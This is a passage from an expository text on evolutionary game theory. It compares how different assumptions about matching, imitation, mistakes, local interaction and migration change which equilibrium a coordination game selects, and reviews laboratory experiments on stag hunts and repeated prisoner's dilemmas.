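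Ellison's test is only a sufficient condition, so it may give no answer or an incomplete one. Take three equilibria, P, Q and R. Moving from P to Q takes 3 mutations, and moving back takes 2. Moving from R takes 5 to reach P and 6 to reach Q, and moving to R from either takes 6. P's tree needs the fewest mutations, 7 against 8 for each of the others. But P has a radius of 3, and reaching it from R takes 5, so it fails the test. P and Q taken together pass, since leaving the pair takes 6 mutations and reaching it takes 5. The test therefore rules out R but does not choose between P and Q. *A ‘Dual’-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* develops a sharper version for such cases. Ellison's original test is still used where it applies, as in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), which uses it for players who adjust their best replies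 for risk.

### How long the long run is

Kandori, Mailath and Rob calculated how long the students in their dormitory example would take to abandon the worse computer. At a mutation rate of 10 per cent, the average wait is about 78 periods with ten students, 420 with twenty and 54,000 with forty. If students reconsider once per semester, the smallest group takes about 39 years and the largest about 27,000. The table compares these times with how long the population in the example game takes to leave the state where everyone plays A, calculated in the same way.

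| Players | Dormitory: wait to leave the worse computer | Example game: wait to leave all A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 periods | 78 periods |
| 20 | 420 periods | 2,400 periods |
| 40 | 54,000 periods | 1.7 million periods |

The waits grow so quickly because a larger population has to exceed its average number of mistakes by more. About 40 per cent of players must make mistakes for the population to leave all A, but only 10 per cent do in a typical period. Ten players need four mistakes instead of the usual one. Forty players need sixteen instead of four, which almost never happens. In the larger groups, the example game takes longer than the dormitory because its threshold is 40 per cent and the dormitory's is a third.

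One of the first objections to this approach was that mistakes must be very rare for the theory to give a sharp prediction, but the population may then not reach the predicted equilibrium within any period of interest. Ellison raised this problem in 1993 and showed that the wait can be much shorter when people interact mainly with their neighbours.

Vanishingly rare mistakes are not always necessary. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) studies finite populations in which chance affects reproduction as well as mutation, so a single mutation can be enough to leave an equilibrium. With *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* as the payoffs in the general two-action game, A is more common than B on average if

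(*N* − 2)*a* + *Nb* > *Nc* + (*N* − 2)*d*,

whatever the mutation rate. In a large population this is the condition for risk dominance. In the example game it becomes 2(*N* − 2) > 4*N*, which is never true, so B is more common at every population size. At a high mutation rate, though, its lead may be small.

Stochastic stability keeps the number of players fixed while the rate of mistakes goes to zero. The answer may differ if the rate of mistakes is fixed at a low level while the population grows. *Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Evolutionary Games with Many Players* (Miękisz, 2012) gives examples with three actions and players who interact only with their neighbours. In some of them, an action is stochastically stable, half-dominant and best for everyone, yet a large enough population hardly ever plays it at a low but fixed rate of mistakes. Such a population would play it often only if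 players almost never made mistakes.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob consider their result most relevant to small groups, because the wait for a change of equilibrium grows with the population, as the table shows. In a group of ten, a few people changing their minds together can plausibly move everyone to another equilibrium, and this may happen several times within the life of the group. In a large population, the initial equilibrium is a better guide to what people will play. Forty players who start at all A and err one time in ten will almost certainly still be near all A after 10,000 periods, although all B is the only stochastically stable equilibrium.

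## Changing how pairs form, how players learn and how they err

The prediction that ten players of the example game will spend nearly all their time at all B depends on assumptions about how players meet, learn and err. In the model, each player's payoff is an average over all possible partners, players adopt whichever action does better on that average, and they make mistakes at the same rate in every state. Economists have changed these assumptions one at a time, and some of the changes make all A the selected equilibrium instead.

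### One actual meeting per period

Robson and Vega-Redondo kept the mutations but changed the pairing. In each period, every player meets one random partner, and players then copy the action with the higher realised average payoff.

Suppose everyone plays B and two players switch to A by mistake. If they are paired with each other, each earns 8 while everyone else earns 6, so A has the higher average payoff and everyone copies it. The probability that they are paired is 1/(*N* − 1), which may be small but does not shrink as the mutation rate falls. A lone A player earns 0, so it takes two mutations to move the population away from all B, however large the population is.

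Leaving all A takes more mutations. Suppose *m* players switch to B. They do best relative to the A players when each of them meets an A player. Each B player then earns 4, and each A player who meets one earns 0. The other *N* − 2*m* A players meet each other and earn 8, so A averages 8(*N* − 2*m*)/(*N* − *m*), which is less than 4 when *m* is greater than *N*/3. With ten players, leaving all A therefore takes four mutations and leaving all B takes two, so all A is stochastically stable.

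The efficient equilibrium can lose in small populations. In a population of two, a single B player earns more than the A player, as in the earlier example of spite. Miękisz shows that, for any population size, there is a game in which the efficient equilibrium loses in all populations below that size. For example, if B earned 7.9 against A instead of 4, all B would be stochastically stable in every population of up to 80.

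This rule responds to the level of payoffs as well as to the differences that determine best replies. Adding 3 to both payoffs against a B partner, as before, makes all B the better equilibrium. If two B players meet in a population of A players, they each earn 9 while the A players earn 8. Two mutations are therefore enough to leave all A, while more than half the population must mutate to leave all B. The rule again selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff. It can do so because imitators compare the payoffs of people who met different partners, whereas a player choosing a best reply compares two actions against the same partners.

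The change is also fast. If everyone copies at once and errs 1 per cent of the time, ten players leave all B after about 2,200 periods on average, compared with 860 billion in the baseline model. A is then ahead 99.8 per cent of the time. When mutations are very rare, the chance per period of leaving all B is about *Nε*²/2, so a larger population leaves sooner. *On the Evolution of Cooperation in General Games of Common Interest* extends the result to games with more actions in which one outcome is best for everybody, and finds relatively fast convergence for any population size.

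### How much luck the result needs

The two A players need luck to get ahead, and they are less likely to do so when there are more rounds of pairing per period. With one round, two A players in a population of ten get ahead one time in nine. If the population goes through ten rounds before anyone revises, they must meet in at least eight of them, which happens less than once in a million times. Two mutations can still be enough, so counting mutations still selects all A. But if the number of rounds goes to infinity before the mutation rate goes to zero, realised average payoffs equal expected ones and the prediction is again all B, as in the baseline.

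Having few meetings between revisions does not favour efficiency by itself. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006), in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, varied the number of interactions between reproduction events and found that selection can favour the inefficient strategy in stag hunts. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result also needs players to copy whichever action had the highest average payoff in the whole population.

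The number of players who copy after a lucky meeting also matters. Miękisz considers a version in which only one player can revise in each period. A meeting of two A players then adds just one more A player before new pairs are drawn at random. In a population of ten, three A players cannot have a higher average payoff than the B players, because at most two of them meet each other, and their average is then 5.33, against 5.71 for B. A third mutation is therefore needed to reach four A players. From there the population can get to all A without further mutations, but only if A players meet each other unusually often in round after round.

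In a large population such a run of luck is extremely unlikely. Miękisz proves that if the mutation rate is low but fixed and players revise one at a time, nearly everyone in a large enough population plays B nearly all the time. In the example game, a population of ten spends equal time at the two equilibria when the mutation rate is about 0.35 per cent, and more time at A only when the rate is lower. With twenty players, the rate must be below about 0.07 per cent for A to be the more frequent equilibrium. All A is stochastically stable in both populations, but twenty players who err once in 500 revisions would mostly play B.

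The same happens if several players can revise at the same time, as long as each player's chance of revising is small enough. If everyone revises together, all A keeps its advantage in large populations at low mutation rates. The prediction therefore depends on when players revise, which most descriptions of the result leave out.

### Mistakes that are rarer in some states

Bergin and Lipman kept the same pairing and learning but let the rate of mistakes depend on which action is better. Players err at rate *ε* when B is better and at rate *ε*^*α* when A is better. If *α* is greater than 1, then as *ε* shrinks, mistakes become much rarer when almost everyone plays A than when almost everyone plays B.

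In a large population, leaving all A takes mistakes by 40 per cent of the players, and leaving all B takes mistakes by 60 per cent. The probabilities of leaving are therefore of order *ε*^(0.4*αN*) for all A and *ε*^(0.6*N*) for all B. Leaving all A is less likely when 0.4*α* exceeds 0.6, so all A becomes stochastically stable when *α* is above 3/2. With ten players, leaving all A takes four mistakes and leaving all B takes seven, so *α* must be above 7/4.

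If *α* = 2 and *ε* = 1 per cent, players err once in 10,000 periods when the population is near all A. With ten players, A is then ahead about 98 per cent of the time. Rarer mistakes near all A make it harder to leave but no easier to reach, so the population takes as long as before to leave all B.

Error rates that differ only by a constant multiple do not have this effect in the limit. If players near all A err a tenth as often as players near all B, each of the four mistakes is ten times rarer, which divides the chance of leaving all A by 10,000 whatever *ε* is. As *ε* goes to zero, the difference between four mistakes and seven eventually outweighs any fixed factor, so all B is still stochastically stable. But the factor can matter a great deal at realistic error rates. With rates of 10 per cent near all B and 1 per cent near all A, A is ahead 82 per cent of the time in a population of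 ten. With rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, A is ahead about 0.5 per cent of the time.

Bergin and Lipman's general theorem covers any population process with a finite number of states and nearly any form of mutation. For every long-run distribution that is possible without mutations, some choice of small mutation rates produces a distribution arbitrarily close to it. In the example game, these possible distributions include every division of time between all A and all B. With ten players and *α* = 7/4, A is ahead 36 per cent of the time in the limit, and multiplying the mutation rate near all A by 0.87 raises this to 50 per cent.

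Adding mutations therefore selects an equilibrium only if the modeller also restricts how their rates vary. Bergin and Lipman present the theorem as a reason to model why mistakes happen. It does not make every pattern of rates plausible. They also mention work by Lawrence Blume in which the error rate in a state falls quickly with the number of visits to it. Players who have long been at one equilibrium then rarely experiment there, so early events can decide where the population stays.

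### Deriving mistakes from their cost

In one natural model, players are less likely to make a mistake when it loses them more. *How Noise Matters* (Blume 1994) makes the log odds of choosing A over B proportional to a function *g* of A's payoff lead. Under the logit rule, *g* is the lead itself. When all mistakes are equally likely, *g* depends only on the sign of the lead.

Blume's central assumption is symmetry, which means that players are as likely to choose B by mistake when A is ahead by some amount as they are to choose A by mistake when B is ahead by that amount. When players revise one at a time, the long-run odds of all A against all B depend on the sum of *g* over all the states between them. In the example game, A's lead is 10*x* − 6, which runs from −6 to 4. The values of *g* at leads between −4 and 4 cancel in pairs, leaving only those between −6 and −4, which all favour B.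 Every symmetric rule of this kind therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in a large population. Blume also shows that for any asymmetric rule there is a coordination game in which it selects the other equilibrium.

The case for B is stronger here if larger losses make mistakes less likely. The first player to leave all A loses 4, and the loss falls to zero by the time 40 per cent have switched, so the average loss is 2. The first to leave all B loses 6, and the loss falls to zero only when 60 per cent have switched, so the average is 3. If only the number of mistakes matters, all B is 1.5 times as hard to leave as all A. Under the logit rule, the difficulty of each route is the number of mistakes times their average loss, which raises the ratio to 2.25. Under the probit rule, where normally distributed shocks disturb payoffs and the difficulty of a mistake grows with the square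 of the loss, the ratio is about 3.4.

The calculation is this simple only because the game has two actions. Sandholm and Staudigl (2014), in *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I*, note that with more actions one has to find the most likely of many possible routes, which may not be the shortest. They show that in a large population this becomes a continuous control problem, which can be solved in some cases.

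Mistakes may also be rarer where they lose more because players take more care there. *Rapid Evolution under Inertia* (Norman 2006) mentions a model by Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull in which players can give up some payoff, called a control cost, to make a mistake less likely. In the example game, such players would have more reason to take care when everyone plays B, where a mistake loses 6, than when everyone plays A, where it loses 4.

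So the reply to Bergin and Lipman depends on which account of mistakes is right, which theory cannot settle but evidence on how people actually err could. If people slip more often when little is at stake, all B is still selected. If they experiment because they are dissatisfied with what they earn, they will experiment more at all B than at all A, and if the difference is large enough, all A is selected instead. The second account violates Blume's symmetry condition because players' behaviour depends on how much they earn as well as on how much they would lose by switching.

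### Players who muddle through

Mistakes can also come from the learning itself. In *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson 1994), a player occasionally compares a recent payoff, which depends partly on luck, with a fixed aspiration level. If the payoff falls short, the player gives up the current action and copies a randomly chosen member of the population, with a small chance of adopting the other action by mistake. Even a player using the better action may therefore abandon it after bad luck. Players change one at a time.

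A gains a player when a B player gives up and copies an A player, and loses one when an A player gives up and copies a B player. Apart from mutations, the chances of finding someone to copy cancel out over the whole range of states, so selection depends on how much more readily one type gives up than the other. If *g*A(*x*) and *g*B(*x*) are the chances that an A player and a B player give up when a share *x* of the population plays A, a large population selects all A when the average of ln *g*B(*x*) over all *x* from 0 to 1 is greater than the average of ln *g*A(*x*).

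Suppose players of the example game give up with a probability of 1 per cent, plus 10 percentage points for each point their payoff falls below 8. The average log is −1.19 for B and −1.16 for A, so all B is selected because its average is slightly lower. The two averages become equal as the background chance of 1 per cent approaches zero. If B against B paid 5 instead of 6, all B would still be risk-dominant, since A would need 5/9 of the population to get ahead. But B's average log would rise to −1.02, above A's, so all A would be selected.

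A can win this way because its players hardly ever abandon it when nearly everyone plays A. In the baseline model, simultaneous mutations carry the population past all the states in between, so only the width of the basin of attraction matters. A population of muddlers must move through those states one by one, so how strongly learning pushes it back matters as well. Binmore and Samuelson show that their model always selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium if it is also risk-dominant, but can select either equilibrium if it is not.

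The result depends on the absolute chance of giving up. Raising everyone's chance by the same amount shrinks the proportional difference between players who earn 8 and players who earn 6. If the increase is large enough, only the average payoffs matter and the risk-dominant equilibrium survives again. To apply this rule, a modeller needs to know how often satisfied people change their behaviour, which the payoff table does not show.

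Muddling also shortens the wait. In Binmore and Samuelson's example, a player in a population of 100 prefers the risk-dominant action once 33 opponents use it, and the mutation rate is one in a thousand. The expected wait is about 300,000 periods, compared with 1.7 × 10⁷² when only mutations can move the population against selection. One mutation is enough to introduce the missing action, and noisy learning can then spread it. Halving the mutation rate roughly doubles the wait with muddling, but multiplies the mutation-only wait by more than eight billion. The wait with muddling still grows with the population, because more players have to give up the better action.

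### Players who like or dislike risk

So far players have judged an action by its average payoff. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, they value an uncertain payoff *R* at

(1/*β*) ln E[e^(*βR*)],

where E stands for the expected value. When *β* is positive, good outcomes count for more and players seek risk. When it is negative, they avoid risk. As *β* approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average.

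The meeting process and the mutations are otherwise standard, with one player revising at a time. A large population therefore selects A if these players prefer it against a partner who is equally likely to play A or B. In the example game the two actions have equal value against that partner when

e^(8*β*) + 1 = e^(4*β*) + e^(6*β*),

which gives *β* = 0 and *β* ≈ 0.14. The first solution is an artefact of multiplying by *β*, since at *β* = 0 the actual averages are 4 and 5. Above 0.14 the population selects all A, and below it all B. A player exactly at the threshold values an even chance of 8 or 0 at about 5.07, although it averages 4, so the required taste for risk is considerable.

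The paper proves that there is always one such threshold when the payoff-dominant equilibrium and the maximin equilibrium differ. The maximin action is the one with the better worst case, here B, which never earns less than 4. If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, the population selects it whatever its attitude to risk. Adding 3 to the payoffs against a B partner makes all B such an equilibrium.

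The same pattern appears when mistakes follow the logit rule, but the threshold in the example game rises to about 0.21. Mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer under that rule, which makes all B harder to leave, so players need a stronger taste for risk to overcome this. The model takes players' attitude to risk as given, so it does not show whether risk-seekers would survive in a population where everyone else plays B and choosing A earns them a fitness of 0.

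### Playing only with neighbours

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison 1993) keeps the baseline model's best replies and constant error rate, but players interact only with a few neighbours. Suppose the players of the example game stand in a circle and each plays with the person on either side. Because B is risk-dominant, it is the better choice for a player with even one neighbour who plays B.

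If two adjacent players in a circle of A players switch to B by mistake, each has a B neighbour and keeps playing B. The players on either side of them now have a B neighbour too, so they switch, and B spreads round the circle. A cannot spread in the same way, because a player at the edge of a group of A players has a B neighbour and switches to B, so the group shrinks from both ends.

With 40 players who err 1 per cent of the time, two neighbours will switch to B by mistake in the same period after about 250 periods on average. B then spreads to everyone within another 19 periods if no further mistakes interrupt it. Under random matching, the population takes about 2 × 10²¹ periods on average to leave the state in which everyone plays A. Larger neighbourhoods slow the process but do not make it depend on the size of the population. With four neighbours on each side, for example, five adjacent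 mistakes are enough for B to spread.

Ellison therefore concludes that evolutionary forces, and not only history, may determine play even in a large population. *Interactive contagion* goes further and finds that if each player in a nearest-neighbour model starts on the risk-dominant action with any positive probability, a sufficiently large population ends up coordinating on it. Under random matching, a population that starts with 90 per cent of players on A goes to all A, but in a large circle two of the remaining B players will almost certainly be neighbours, and B spreads from there.

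Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, reports that local interaction also answers two other objections to the baseline model, one of them Bergin and Lipman's. In a circle of 40 players, two mistakes are enough to move the population away from everyone playing A, but moving it away from everyone playing B takes at least 20, because B spreads back as long as any two adjacent players still use it. Reversing the prediction would therefore need an *α* of at least 10 instead of about 3/2, and this minimum rises with the population.

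The other objection is that an action nobody would sensibly choose can change the result. Suppose the example game also has an action D that always earns −1, and that A earns 1,000 and B earns 0 against a D player. In a randomly matched population of 100 B players, a single player choosing D by mistake makes A the best reply for everyone else, which is enough to move the population away from everyone playing B. In a circle, the same mistake moves only the two neighbours to A. When the D player switches to A too, the three A players are surrounded by B players and soon switch back to B.

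Players who copy successful neighbours can reach the opposite equilibrium. Weidenholzer describes several models in which local imitation leads to efficient conventions. Suppose each player in the circle still plays with two neighbours but can see two places in each direction, and copies whoever earned most. In a group of three A players, the middle one averages 8. The B player next to the group averages 5 and sees the middle player, so they switch to A. The A players at the edges average only 4, but they also see the middle player, so they stay with A. The group therefore grows, although each player at its edge would do better by switching to B.

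### Moving to a better town

In a fixed neighbourhood, a B player can make an A neighbour switch, but B loses this advantage if the neighbour can leave instead. *Competition Among Conventions* (Oechssler, 1993) models people who live in towns and meet only others from their own town. At the start, each action is the convention in at least one town. Players can occasionally choose both a town and an action, and they take the combination that earns most at that moment.

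Suppose there is an A town and a B town. Anyone in the B town can earn 8 by moving and playing A, instead of the 6 they get by staying. Nobody in the A town can gain by moving or switching. The B town therefore empties without any mutations, at a speed that does not depend on population size. If each resident has a 10 per cent chance of revising their choice in every period, about half have left after seven periods and 99 per cent after 44. Oechssler proves more generally that if the best symmetric equilibria are strict and the process settles down, it settles on an efficient convention.

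The assumption that an A town already exists is essential. If everyone plays B everywhere, a player gains nothing by moving or by switching to A. More than 75 per cent of an A town's residents must also play A for the town to attract anyone from a B town, where players earn 6. A share of 60 per cent is enough to make A the best reply within the town, but even at 70 per cent A earns only 5.6, so residents do better by leaving for a B town.

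Restrictions on movement can also preserve the worse convention. Weidenholzer describes a model in which not everyone can move to their preferred location, so some players remain stuck where everybody plays B and both conventions may survive.

Players who choose individual partners instead of towns face a similar problem, and the outcome depends on how much making a link deducts from a player's payoff. Weidenholzer reports that a small deduction favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, while a large one favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium in two of the three models surveyed. The example game shows why. If the deduction is 1, a B player gains by linking to an A player, who then earns 0 from the meeting. If it is 5, the B player would lose by making that link, because the meeting yields only 4. Players then link only to their own kind, for a net gain of 3 from each link between A players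 and 1 from each link between B players.

The table shows which equilibrium each assumption selects in the example game. The speeds are how quickly a population at the other equilibrium reaches the selected one.

| Assumption | Equilibrium selected | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs over all partners, equal error rates | All B | Very slow in large populations |
| One actual pairing, everyone copies the higher realised average | All A, except in very small groups | Fast |
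| The same pairing, one player revises at a time | All A if mistakes are extremely rare, otherwise all B in large populations | Depends on long runs of lucky meetings when moving to all A |
| Error rate near all A is *ε*^*α*, with *α* above 3/2 | All A in large populations | As slow as leaving all B in the baseline model |
| Mistakes rarer when they lose more (logit or probit) | All B | Slow in large populations |
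| Aspirations and noisy imitation, with the chances of giving up used above | All B, narrowly; all A if B against B pays 5 | Much faster than the baseline when mutations are rare |
| Risk-seeking best replies, *β* above 0.14 | All A in large populations | Slow in large populations |
| Best replies to two neighbours in a circle | All B | Fast, even in large populations |
| Imitation in a circle, seeing two places each way | All A | Needs only three adjacent mistakes |
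| Free movement between towns, with an A town at the start | All A | Fast, without mutations |

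## Comparing the predictions with experiments

The example game leads to all A under some assumptions and to all B under others, so which outcome to expect depends on how people actually learn and make mistakes. In a typical experiment, a dozen or more students play the same game many times with partners assigned by a computer, and keep the money they earn. Money takes the place of fitness, and strategies spread through learning or imitation rather than reproduction.

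Such an experiment is a fair test only if subjects know the payoffs and have enough rounds to learn. The computer must also keep pairing them at random, because people may play differently if they expect to meet again. Finally, researchers must write down the prediction before seeing the data, because there are so many adjustment rules that one of them will fit almost any result.

### Group size and the slide to the lowest effort

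*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an early and much-cited experiment in which students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Any outcome in which all players choose the same effort is a strict equilibrium, but each player earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1.

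Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that subjects' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent were choosing an effort of 1, the worst equilibrium. When the experimenters made effort free, 96 per cent chose 7 by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds. Subjects evidently understood the game and were reacting to the risk that somebody else would choose a low effort.

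With the same payoffs, 90 per cent of subjects who kept the same partner reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, while the efforts of those who changed partners every round drifted with no clear trend.

The basins of attraction fit this pattern. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. In a group of 15, all 14 others must choose 7, so each has to be more than 95 per cent likely to do so for 7 to be the better choice. In a pair, the threshold is exactly 50 per cent, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other, which may be why re-paired subjects drifted. A player with a lasting partner can also hope to influence what the partner does next.

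Crawford found that evolutionary stability matched these results surprisingly well, but he made the comparison after the experiment. He thought a full explanation would have to allow for the differences between learning and evolution.

In a related experiment, payoffs depended on the median effort in a group of nine, so one cautious player could not bring the whole group down to low effort. With three minor exceptions, these groups settled within five or ten rounds at the equilibrium that matched their first median. The starting point also decides the outcome in a large population with few mutations.

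### Two-action coordination games

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments on stag hunts, with 970 subjects in 90 sessions. As in the example game, A is the efficient action and B is the cautious one. By the eighth round, nearly everyone chose A in the two treatments where A was risk-dominant. Where B was risk-dominant, the share choosing A ranged from 0 to 90 per cent.

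Pairing that was not fully random may explain some of this spread. Several experiments used games in which A is better only if the partner is more than 80 per cent likely to choose it. In those games, Dal Bó and colleagues found that subjects chose A more often when they could expect to play the same partner more times.

Payoff differences also matter, even when the basins stay the same. In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck compared three games that all had this 80 per cent threshold. Each game had 64 subjects, who played for 75 rounds in groups of eight. A player who deviated alone from the all-A equilibrium lost twice the payoff gap between the two equilibria in the first game, a fifth of it in the second and an eleventh of it in the third. By the eighth round, the share choosing A was 31 per cent in the first game, 55 per cent in the second and 71 per cent in the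 third. The last figure includes 64 subjects from a later experiment with the same game. Counting mutations gives the same answer for all three games, so it does not account for this difference.

The reason is less certain, because A was also relatively riskier in the game with the largest losses. A's payoff in that game varied nine times as much as B's with the partner's choice, compared with one and a half times in the game with the smallest losses. Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen separated the two effects in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. Choices did not change when they raised the losses from a wrong choice and kept this ratio fixed, but subjects chose B much more often when they kept the losses fixed and made A relatively riskier.

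Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment, in which 70 subjects played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds and never met the same partner twice. The basins predict that the share choosing A in each game will rise if it starts above the threshold and fall if it starts below. The table shows seven of the games.

| Share on A needed for A to be better | Chose A in round 1 | Chose A in round 15 |
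|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 24% | 84% | 97% |

The prediction is right for 13 of the 16 games. It fails in the rows for 55, 47 and 43 per cent, where the share started above the threshold and still fell. The shares are averages over four sessions, and sessions of the same game could end far apart. In the 43 per cent game, one session finished with more than 90 per cent on A and another with less than 20 per cent.

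The game with a threshold of 62 per cent is the closest to the example game. It pays 90 for A against A, 20 for A against B, 65 for B against A and 60 for B against B. When it was one of 16 games on the screen, the share choosing A fell to 20 per cent. Another 68 subjects played only this game, with the same payoffs and random pairing, and the share choosing A rose with experience to high levels. That share also began higher, so the two groups may have started on different sides of the threshold.

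Dal Bó and colleagues found that the other games on the screen affected choices, at least in the first round. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, offer a possible explanation, which is that people adapt their limited attention to the range of games they expect, so they judge payoffs less precisely when that range is wide. Their subjects coordinated more often when payoffs came from a narrower range, and Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this imprecision.

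Attitudes to risk seem to matter less than one might expect. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 subjects in chances of winning a fixed prize, a method meant to make people risk-neutral over points, and these subjects made almost the same choices as the others. Risk attitudes may still affect how a group starts. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* assigned histories of play at random and found that a bad history makes the efficient equilibrium harder to reach. But comparing groups that made their own histories exaggerates this effect, partly because those groups differ in their attitudes to risk.

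According to *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem*, players in fixed neighbourhoods mostly end up at the inefficient outcome, but efficient play becomes more common when they can choose their neighbours. This fits the models of moving between towns.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Experiments on repeated games usually keep a pair together for one match, end it after a random number of rounds, and then form new pairs. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, final version 2018) pooled data from 15 such papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices.

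Short experiments can understate the effect of repetition on cooperation. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first match and from 20 to 81 per cent by the fifteenth. Early experimenters gave each subject a single match per treatment and concluded that repetition made little difference.

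The table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a match.

| Treatments where cooperation is | 1st match | 7th match | 15th match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| An equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Risk dominance here compares always defecting with cooperating until the partner defects. When cooperation could be sustained but was not risk-dominant, subjects cooperated about as rarely as people in one-shot games. The size of the basins of attraction helps to explain the large variation that risk dominance leaves unexplained. In one treatment, conditional cooperation earns more than always defecting once 5 per cent of the population adopts it, and 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in the seventh match. In another, that threshold is 35 per cent, and 30 per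 cent of subjects cooperated in the same match.

One treatment used the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in different units. Its continuation probability of 0.75 met both thresholds, 0.5 and 0.6, and at that probability tit for tat is fitter than always defecting once it makes up more than 20 per cent of the population. In the first round of the seventh match, 54 per cent of the 114 subjects cooperated. Given the basins of attraction, that share is large enough for cooperation to take over, but it had not yet done so.

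Subjects seem to learn from small samples, roughly as in Young's model of conventions. A subject whose last partner opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. If the previous match had lasted 15 rounds instead of five, the likelihood rose by another six points, even though most subjects who were asked had a good idea of the average match length. When a group starts near a threshold, chance experiences like these can push it across.

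To find out which rules people follow, researchers either estimate them from choices or ask subjects to specify a plan. Choices can't distinguish many of the rules while everyone cooperates, and asking for a plan may change how people think, but the two methods give broadly similar results. Always defecting, tit for tat, and cooperating until the first defection accounted for most play in 15 of 17 treatments. Win-stay, lose-shift, which Fudenberg and Maskin used as their example of a stable cooperative strategy, was never common. Unconditional cooperators made up at most 8 per cent in 16 of the treatments and 24 per cent in the other, below the 4/9 at which defectors begin to gain against tit for tat in the earlier example.

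In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found that subjects who choose the risky, efficient action in a stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated dilemmas. The same people may be drawn to cooperation in both games. A laboratory population therefore starts with a mix of types, even though everyone has read the same instructions.

### Cooperation among strangers

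Kandori's contagion equilibrium makes cooperation possible when partners change every round, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether people achieve it. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, compared fixed and random pairs at a continuation probability of 0.9. In fixed pairs, 70 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh match. In random pairs, cooperation did not become the norm, even when subjects received some information about their opponents. By contrast, Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, found that anonymous strangers can sustain cooperation.

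Group size probably explains part of the disagreement. Camera and Casari used groups of four, and Duffy and Ochs used groups of up to 14. The threat of contagion is weaker in a larger group, because defection takes longer to spread. Camera and Casari also used a higher continuation probability, 0.95, and payoffs that made defecting less tempting. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, we cannot tell from comparing them how much each difference contributed.

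Equilibrium alone would not lead us to expect much cooperation in either experiment. Contagion has a much smaller basin of attraction than tit for tat has in fixed pairs, so cooperation among strangers needs far more cooperators at the start, and a few early defections can discourage them from cooperating.

Camera and Casari's subjects mostly punished selectively, unlike contagion players, who punish everyone they meet. Some ways of monitoring and punishing individuals raised cooperation significantly. These findings fit the theoretical results in which people can cooperate with most partners and still defect against known defectors.

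### How people make mistakes

The baseline model assumes that players choose best replies and err at the same rate in every state. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, tested this with people playing coordination games in networks. Best replies to the current situation accounted for 96 per cent of decisions, which supports the first assumption, but the error rate was not constant. Subjects deviated from the best reply less often when deviating would lose them more, and some people deviated more often than others. Deviations also depended on recent payoffs, in a way that suggested trial and error.

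Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied a large population of two groups that preferred different equilibria. Most choices were again best replies. But the error rate depended on what the best reply would earn, not on what the mistaken action would earn. It also differed between the groups and fell over time.

These findings support different equilibria in the example game. If people err less when a mistake loses more, the case for all B is stronger, as under the logit rule. But if they err less when the best reply earns more, errors are rarer at all A, which strengthens the case for all A.

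The difference in error rates would have to be large to change the prediction. Suppose ten players err 4 per cent of the time near all B, in line with the overall rate that Mäs and Nax found. Players near all A would then have to err only about 0.3 per cent of the time, a thirteenth as often, for the population to spend half its time with more players choosing A than B. Neither experiment compared error rates at two equilibria like these, so whether they differ this much is still an open question, which a laboratory experiment could test.

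### What a laboratory cannot reach

At an error rate of 4 per cent, ten players who all start by playing A take about 2,300 rounds on average to leave that equilibrium, and ten who all start by playing B take about 57 million. A session of 75 rounds has roughly a 3 per cent chance of including even one departure from the all-A equilibrium. Experiments of normal length are therefore too short to measure how a population divides its time between the two equilibria. They can only measure the error rates and learning rules, which the modeller has to extrapolate.

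Experiments are even less able to test the limit of vanishing mutation, because the wait for a population to switch equilibria grows without bound as errors become rarer. Lim and Neary's finding that errors decline over time also casts some doubt on using the limit at all. With declining errors, the starting point may keep its influence, as in Blume's work on error rates that fall with experience.

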